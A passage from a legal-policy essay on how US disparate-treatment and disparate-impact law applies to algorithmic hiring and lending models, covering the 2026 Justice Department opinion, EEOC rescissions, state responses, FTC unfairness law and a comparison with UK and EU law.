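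Kim adds that a rejected white applicant may be unable to show that the developer's concern for race caused the rejection, because many models are possible for any task and chance affects which one training produces. According to Kim, Bent (2020) thinks this is simple to test, and proposes in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* removing the fairness constraint, running the model again and seeing whether the applicant's result changes. Experiments by Lohaus and colleagues give each side some support. Changing the inferred sex altered far more decisions than chance did, which is evidence of unequal treatment overall. But retraining also changed some decisions, so the researchers could not say which individuals had lost out because of their sex.

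In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) would allow some uses of race even when a model scores an individual. She accepts that setting different cut-offs for different races is disparate treatment, but argues that a model may use race to decide which other facts matter. Suppose unstable housing predicts reoffending less well for Black defendants than for white defendants. A model that ignored race would overstate the risk of Black defendants in unstable housing, while a model that used race could give their housing less weight.

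Such a model would fail an attribute-flip test. Kim replies that this test suits human decision-makers, and that courts should instead examine the designer's choices when the decision is made by software. That view is hard to reconcile with *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), where the Supreme Court described the causation test as "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". A judge who applied this literally to a model would change the entry for race and see if the output changed.

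### A race-conscious aim behind a neutral rule

The opposing argument is that a lender that picks a model because it approves more members of B has a discriminatory purpose under *Feeney*, even if the model is blind. If the lender has a fixed number of loans, each extra approval in B means one fewer in A.

*Students for Fair Admissions* (2023) strengthened this argument. As Fagan explains, the Supreme Court reasoned that a college has a limited number of places, so an advantage for applicants of one race is a disadvantage for the others. It also objected that the admissions programs had no measurable goals and no end point. The same reasoning could apply to jobs and loans. If a college may not do indirectly what it may not do directly, a firm that chooses a neutral rule to reach a racial target may be no safer legally than one that uses race openly.

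The decision did not settle that question. The Court allowed colleges to consider how race had affected an applicant's life, and the dissenting justices thought colleges could still recruit by income or ability to speak several languages. Fagan notes that neutral criteria with a racial aim have since come under challenge, citing *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023). A federal appeals court upheld a selective high school's race-neutral admissions policy in that case about a month before the Supreme Court's decision, and the Supreme Court later declined to review the case.

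In *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means*, Hellman offers a way to reconcile the cases. She reads the equal protection guarantee as containing separate bans on treating people differently by race and on intending to harm them. On that reading, a neutral policy adopted to include more people need not violate either ban. A challenger would reply that when places are limited, the person who loses one is harmed whatever the intention.

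Employers can also argue from the text of Title VII. The third step of an impact claim makes an employer liable for refusing a less discriminatory alternative. An employer can hardly look for one without comparing results by race, so it would be odd for the same statute to prohibit the search. This argument assumes that the impact provisions are valid, which the Justice Department disputed in 2026.

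### Measuring a disparity

Measuring outcomes by race does not change anyone's result, so it carries little legal risk under either side's argument. Kim considers auditing a model for unjustified disparities lawful. The Greenlining Institute, an advocacy group, argues that *Students for Fair Admissions* still allows firms to use demographic data to test systems for bias. In *Ricci*, the Court condemned New Haven's decision to discard exam results, not its comparison of those results by race.

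### Choosing among models

In the earlier example of two equally accurate models, a lender that switches from Model 1 to Model 2 approves 50 more people in B and 50 fewer in A. Kim would probably allow this, since nobody in A was entitled to Model 1. Her opponents would point out that the lender chose Model 2 because of its racial effect, and that 50 creditworthy people in A lost loans as a result.

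Timing probably matters. A lender that compares the models on old records before accepting new applications is designing a process. If it runs Model 1 on this month's applicants, sees the results by race and then switches, it looks much more like New Haven. Kim thinks *Ricci* will rarely apply to algorithms, because the firefighters had spent months studying for an exam the city had announced, while most applicants haven't relied on a particular model. In 2022, she found no case law on whether race-conscious model-building is discrimination. Neither *Ricci* nor *Students for Fair Admissions* directly settles that question, since neither involved an algorithm.

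### Repairing data

The legal risk of a repair depends on what it corrects. If supervisors rated Black employees lower than equally productive colleagues, Kim thinks the employer may remove those ratings from the training data, because white employees have no right to an advantage that comes from biased records. She takes the same view of collecting more data on an underrepresented group or choosing a less biased target variable.

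Relabelling records until the groups have equal approval rates is riskier. Kim expects a model to be more vulnerable the more it seems designed to produce proportional results regardless of other considerations. Some scholars, including Cofone, argue that repairing data before training avoids disparate treatment because the finished model never receives the protected attribute. Lohaus and colleagues disagree, arguing that blind networks trained for equal results treat people differently by inferred race or sex, which is still disparate treatment.

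Courts have not adopted either position. The intent claims against Workday failed for lack of evidence of purpose. A claimant would have a stronger argument against a developer who relabels records by race, because that developer has at least used race deliberately. Quantile repair is riskier because it also adjusts each new applicant's scores by group. If the scores came from an employment test, this would conflict with Title VII's ban on adjusting them by race or sex.

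### Setting group thresholds

Kim and Hellman both regard using different cut-offs for different races as disparate treatment. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court rejected one of New Haven's proposed alternatives because it would have violated Title VII's ban on adjusting test results by race. Kim notes that a model using only information from résumés might not count as a "test", and that the ban doesn't apply outside employment. Even so, she expects courts to object to thresholds that guarantee each race a fixed share.

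A firm could try to defend group thresholds as affirmative action. Bent considers this the most promising defense for employers who build race-aware models, relying on *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), in which the Supreme Court upheld a voluntary affirmative action plan. For governments, Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, warn that the college admissions cases bar fixed numerical weights for race. They find the public contracting cases more promising, which, according to Stanford HAI, have long permitted explicit racial preferences. But those cases require strong evidence that a remedy for past discrimination is necessary, and the Court drew on them for its standard in *Ricci*. These proposals predate *Students for Fair Admissions*, which makes any defense of explicit preferences harder.

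European law gives firms more room to correct indirect discrimination, according to Lohaus and colleagues. They think the United States needs new legislation to allow developers to use these methods openly.

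## Does the law still treat disparate impact as a separate wrong?

In the United States, Title VII still prohibits disparate impact without requiring proof of intent, as do some other federal and state laws. But the federal government has largely stopped enforcing the federal bans on disparate impact, and since June 2026 the Justice Department has argued that unequal results matter only as evidence of hidden intent. The EU and the UK still prohibit indirect discrimination by statute.

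### Two theories of the wrong

On the first theory, a barrier is wrong if it excludes a group without an adequate reason, whatever the employer's motive. Duke Power's diploma rule in *Griggs* was wrong on this theory because it excluded Black workers who could have done the jobs. On the second theory, only intentional discrimination is wrong. Unequal results help courts detect it, because an employer that keeps a pointless rule with a heavy racial effect may well want that effect.

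The theories often lead to the same verdict, but they differ when a court is confident that nobody had a bad motive. Suppose an employer buys a test that predicts nothing about job performance and rejects most Black applicants, and its emails show that it chose the test for its low price. The employer is liable under the first theory but not under the pure form of the second, because there the disparity could prove only a bad motive, which the emails have rebutted.

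### The constitutional argument

The Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on law, adopted a version of the second theory on June 9, 2026. Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, had asked whether Title VII's impact provisions were constitutional as her agency applied them. The Office's argument runs as follows:

1. The Constitution forbids the government to treat people differently by race, but it does not guarantee equal results.
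2. The government may not pressure private employers into doing what it may not do itself.
3. Nearly every job requirement has an unequal effect on some group, so an employer who could be sued over each one has a strong incentive to watch its racial results and adjust them. New Haven did this in *Ricci* when it threw out its exam results.
4. Unless courts confine it, impact liability therefore pushes employers into racial discrimination.

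The Office reads Title VII's impact provisions as a device to "smoke out" intentional discrimination, a phrase from Justice Antonin Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci*. It did not conclude that the statute is void, because lawyers prefer a reading that avoids constitutional trouble if the text allows one. Under the Office's reading, claimants would not have to prove what anyone was thinking, but the circumstances would have to make intentional discrimination a significant likelihood.

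The Office's best recent precedent is *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a case about voting districts. Congress had amended the Voting Rights Act to prohibit certain discriminatory results, but the Supreme Court read the amended section to impose liability only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

The third step is a claim about how employers behave, and the Office supports it mainly with *Ricci*, a case the city lost. Some evidence from lending points the other way. The lenders that Black and colleagues studied responded to impact liability by testing their models, and some rejected any alternative that was even slightly less accurate, which a firm that felt compelled to meet a quota would be unlikely to do.

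### Three changes to how claimants prove impact

The Office would change each step of an impact claim, starting with business necessity. An employer would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose, and courts would presume that ordinary requirements are job-related. Its examples of such requirements include aptitude tests and high school diplomas, which the Supreme Court struck down in *Griggs*. The Office argues that the facts of *Griggs* carried a serious risk of intentional discrimination because the company had segregated its jobs by race. But the Court had accepted a finding that there was no discriminatory intent.

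This standard is far lower than the one in the EEOC's 1978 guidelines on employee selection. If an employer's test has an adverse impact, the guidelines generally expect the employer to produce a validation study, which checks whether the test predicts or measures job performance. The Office counts 34 "essential" items that an employer must document for one type of study, and considers this burden a reason employers might prefer to balance their results by race.

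The second change is that claimants would have to name a specific practice in their first complaint and give facts showing that it caused the disparity, rather than other practices or outside circumstances. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Judge Lin let the impact claims go forward based on one man's many rejections. A judge who followed the Office might require more, though rejected applicants rarely have data on other applicants before a case starts.

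The third change would require a claimant to prove that an alternative practice has less disparate impact and serves the employer equally well, including on cost. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", the employer would win.

With statistical models, almost everything is debatable in this sense. In the earlier example, two models each made 100 mistakes on 1,000 applicants, but Model 1 had an impact ratio of 0.67 and Model 2 had a ratio of 1.00. Suppose the models disagree on 100 of the applicants, and each model is right on 50 of those. The standard error of the difference in their accuracy is then √100 / 1,000, or one percentage point. The employer could say that Model 2 might be a percentage point or two less accurate, and no one could rule that out from the test data.

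The opinion also puts employers at legal risk whether or not they switch to a model with a smaller disparity. The Office describes even race-neutral actions as intentional discrimination when their purpose is to alter the racial balance, so an employer that switched to Model 2 because of its smaller disparity could face a claim from the applicants who lost out. If it refused to switch, and the two models were equally good, the refusal would be evidence of intent to discriminate against group B.

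### Replies from former officials and the states

On July 1, a group of former federal officials called EEO Leaders, including the former EEOC chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal. The law firm Husch Blackwell summarises it in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). The group points out that since 1964 Title VII has also prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities, which is language about effects. They add that the majority in *Ricci* reconciled the two halves of the statute, and that no other justice joined Scalia's opinion. They also object that the Justice Department offers no evidence that disparate impact law pressures employers to make decisions based on race.

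The former officials' reply is strongest on business necessity. The 1991 amendment requires employers to prove it, and a presumption that every plausible requirement is job-related shifts much of that burden back to workers. The reply is weaker on *Callais*. The former officials say that the case concerned deliberate racial line-drawing in elections and has no bearing on employment. The difference is real, but *Callais* also shows that the present Court will read an intent requirement into a statute that Congress amended to cover results.

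On September 17, fourteen states responded with the State Attorneys General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, which argues that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite laws that Congress passed. The housing advocacy group NFHA (2026) welcomed the guidance's release and notes that it covers housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare.

The attorneys general accept part of the second theory. They write that examining unequal effects can expose "well-disguised intentional discrimination", but they also want disparate impact law to remove unjustified barriers that nobody intended. Both sides agree that disparities can be evidence of motive, but they disagree about whether disparities should matter legally for any other reason.

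### When nobody intended to discriminate

The second theory would exempt most of the algorithms discussed so far. If a model learns Rule 2 from accurate repayment records, the lender can give the innocent explanation that district helped to predict repayment. It can give the same explanation for any feature that training selects.

Automation also makes a disparity weaker evidence of intent. Suppose 10% of employers want to exclude group B, and 80% of those end up with a large disparity. If only 10% of the innocent employers do too, the chance that an employer with a large disparity intended it is

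(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 47%

Suppose instead that all the employers use trained models, and that proxies and biased labels produce a large disparity at 60% of the innocent ones. The chance that a large disparity reflects intent falls to 0.08 / 0.62, or about 13%. These numbers are invented, but the chance falls as unintended disparities become more common. A doctrine that uses disparities only to infer intent therefore finds fewer employers liable, even if group B is losing more jobs.

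The hospital program that predicted cost is a good test of the two theories. Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to qualify for extra care, though nobody appears to have wanted that, and predicting cost was a rational choice for an organisation that pays for care. Under the first theory, the program was an unjustified barrier if predicting illness would have served its purpose equally well. Under the second, the disparity would matter only if the manufacturer had learned of an equally good target and refused to use it. Even then, the manufacturer could have answered that the illness model was less useful for controlling spending.

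Some claims about algorithms would survive under the Office's version. Deliberate use of a proxy is disparate treatment under any theory. A feature with no plausible connection to the job could still create liability, though an employer can usually cite the correlation that the model found.

As a defender of the second theory could point out, firms have their own reasons to fix some unintended faults, since refusing good workers or borrowers costs money. A lender that discovers it has been refusing creditworthy people in group B can profit by approving them. But a health insurer gains nothing by abandoning a model that predicts its costs accurately, and an employer may never learn how the people it rejected would have performed.

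Burrows argues for the first theory in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She thinks the law should hold a résumé-scoring program to the same standard as a written test, which is whether it measures what the job requires. An employer can check this without knowing anyone's motives, which helps when even the employer can't explain why the program rejected someone.

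### What federal law prohibits now

This section distinguishes federal statutes, agency rules and enforcement policy. A statute binds courts until Congress changes it. An agency can rescind its own rules, usually after inviting public comment. Enforcement policy determines only which cases the government itself brings. The table covers only disparate impact because disparate treatment remains unlawful in every field listed.

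| Field | Impact claims under the statute | Agency rules |
|---|---|---|
| Employment (race, sex, religion, national origin) | Title VII expressly provides for them | The EEOC is rescinding its 1978 guidelines |
| Employment (age) | The Supreme Court recognised them in 2005 | The June 2026 opinion leaves them aside |
| Housing | The Supreme Court recognised them in 2015 | The housing department proposed in January 2026 to remove its rule |
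| Credit | The text does not mention them, and the Supreme Court has not ruled | The credit rule has excluded them since July 21, 2026 |
| Federally funded programmes (race, national origin) | Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination | The Justice Department removed them in December 2025 |

Enforcement changed first. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. That September, the EEOC told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact. The Justice Department describes its June 2026 opinion as a further step in carrying out the order. In August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, also abandoned disparate-impact cases. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the agency argued that such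 cases exceed its authority and effectively make companies take race into account.

The December 2025 rule concerns Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money, such as hospitals and universities. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that private individuals could not sue under Title VI's disparate-impact rules. Only the government could enforce them, so rescinding them ended disparate-impact claims under Title VI in programmes that the Justice Department funds. Other departments have rescinded similar rules.

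The change is less final in credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau now reads the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as covering only intentional discrimination, but since 2024 federal courts have had to interpret statutes without deferring to agencies. Group B's applicants could therefore still argue that the Act covers Rule 2, though without the regulation that used to support that argument. In housing, the 2015 decision would still apply if the department withdrew its rule.

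The EEOC is close to rescinding the 1978 guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. In July, it sent the White House a final rule to do so and a proposal to drop the related record-keeping, according to Constangy's *The Big Ten* (2026). The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's own personnel office, has already removed the guidelines from its hiring regulations but kept the requirement that federal selection methods be job-related. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* dates that change to July 31 and predicts little practical effect on private employers.

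The EEOC is withdrawing narrower advice as well. In October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal histories (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). None of this changes Title VII, so an employer sued for disparate impact cannot defend itself by saying that the agency had stopped bringing such cases.

### Private and state claims

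The Office's opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts, a point Husch Blackwell stresses in advising employers not to rely on it. A worker must still take a Title VII complaint to the EEOC before suing, but if the agency closes the complaint, it issues a notice that allows the worker to sue. *Mobley v. Workday* is a private suit of this kind. Its main group claim concerns age, which the Office's argument does not cover because, in the Office's view, the Constitution treats racial classifications much more strictly than those based on age.

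Private lawsuits are a limited substitute for government ones. Workers who prove only disparate impact can recover back pay but no damages for other harm, so a lawyer may hesitate to pay for an expensive analysis of someone else's model. A federal agency can also demand records before it sues, while a private claimant has to get past a motion to dismiss before demanding them.

States have their own laws. For example, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. It also bars them from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. An Illinois employer whose hiring model had learned the equivalent of Rule 2 could therefore face a claim even if nobody had chosen the feature.

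State disparate impact laws may face federal challenges. Executive Order 14281 also directed the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate impact liability. Title VII generally preserves state discrimination laws, except where they require something Title VII prohibits. If a court agreed that deliberately reducing a racial disparity is disparate treatment, opponents could argue that state disparate impact laws require conduct that Title VII prohibits.

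### Measurement without employers' reports

Since 1966, private employers with at least 100 workers have had to report their workforce to the EEOC each year by sex, race and type of job. In July 2026, the EEOC (2026) proposed to end these reports and the equivalent ones for unions, schools and local governments. It argues that the reports make employers classify people by race even when no one has alleged discrimination, and that they may encourage employers to discriminate to improve their figures. The EEOC could still request records from a particular employer while investigating a complaint.

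The loss would affect finding discrimination more than proving it. The reports count employees, not applicants, so nobody can calculate an impact ratio from them. They show, for instance, that women held 34.5% of senior positions in 2023, but not whether the reason was hiring, promotion or resignations. They also contain nothing about age or disability.

These reports let regulators and researchers compare employers. According to the Associated Press, they cover about 73,000 employers and more than 50 million workers, and the EEOC has used them to decide whether one complaint might be part of a larger pattern. In a recent investigation of a California supermarket chain, they showed that nearly all of its employees were Hispanic. An analyst could also use them to check whether employers that adopted the same screening software then hired fewer women than similar employers did. Employers would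 also be worse off without the reports. Former officials quoted in Bricker's *EEOC Votes To Rescind Data Reporting Requirements* (2026) say that industry figures help companies spot problems in their own workforces early.

Applicant records matter more for an impact claim, and the 1978 guidelines cover them. On June 24, two weeks after the Justice Department declared the guidelines unconstitutional, the White House renewed approval for this record-keeping until June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026). The EEOC's separate proposal would end it sooner. If both sets of records disappeared, a claimant might have to estimate race from names and addresses, which produces errors.

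Some data would remain. The Employer Handbook's *The EEOC Just Broke Ground on EEO-1's Funeral* lists California, Illinois and Massachusetts as states with their own reporting requirements, with Colorado to follow in 2027. Employers may also keep records for their own audits, but many are becoming less willing to publish them. In 2025, 24 of the 100 largest listed US companies withheld the kind of reports they had released the year before.

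### Could unfair-practices law fill the gap?

The FTC Act prohibits unfair business practices without requiring proof of intent. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Rule 2 might qualify, because a creditworthy southerner loses a loan, cannot see or change the rule, and gets nothing in return if a more accurate model was available.

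The FTC applied the law to an algorithm in 2023, when it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, and did so more often in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. Under its new position, the FTC could still bring a case about inaccurate software, as long as the case did not depend on unequal effects.

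That limit matters because unfairness law measures total injury regardless of who suffers it. Model 1 refused 100 creditworthy applicants, all from group B, while Model 2 refused 50 from each group. A test that only adds up harm would treat the two models the same. The law can therefore apply to needlessly inaccurate models, but it can apply to an unequal distribution of mistakes only if a court accepts that the inequality is itself an injury.

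States can go further under their own consumer laws. In 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general alleged that the student lender Earnest had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using a model that considered the average default rate at each applicant's college. Earnest settled for $2.5 million. The case relied partly on the state's ban on unfair practices. Such laws fit loans better than jobs, because a job applicant is not obviously a consumer.

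### The contrast with Europe

European governments have made no comparable retreat. The EU's racial equality directive still requires member states to prohibit indirect discrimination, and section 19 of the UK's Equality Act still prohibits it in Britain. Under both, an employer needs more than a plausible business reason to justify a disparate impact. Intent does affect the remedy in Britain, where an employment tribunal that finds unintentional indirect discrimination must consider other remedies before it awards compensation.

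British law also takes a different view of causation from the Justice Department's. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants had to pass a test to become eligible for promotion. Ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody could explain why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain it, but did have to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage and that they had suffered that disadvantage themselves. The employer could then try to justify the test, or show that a particular candidate had failed for an unrelated reason, such as not finishing it. Someone rejected by a model with hundreds of features would be in much the same position, able to show that the model disadvantages a group but not which feature is responsible.
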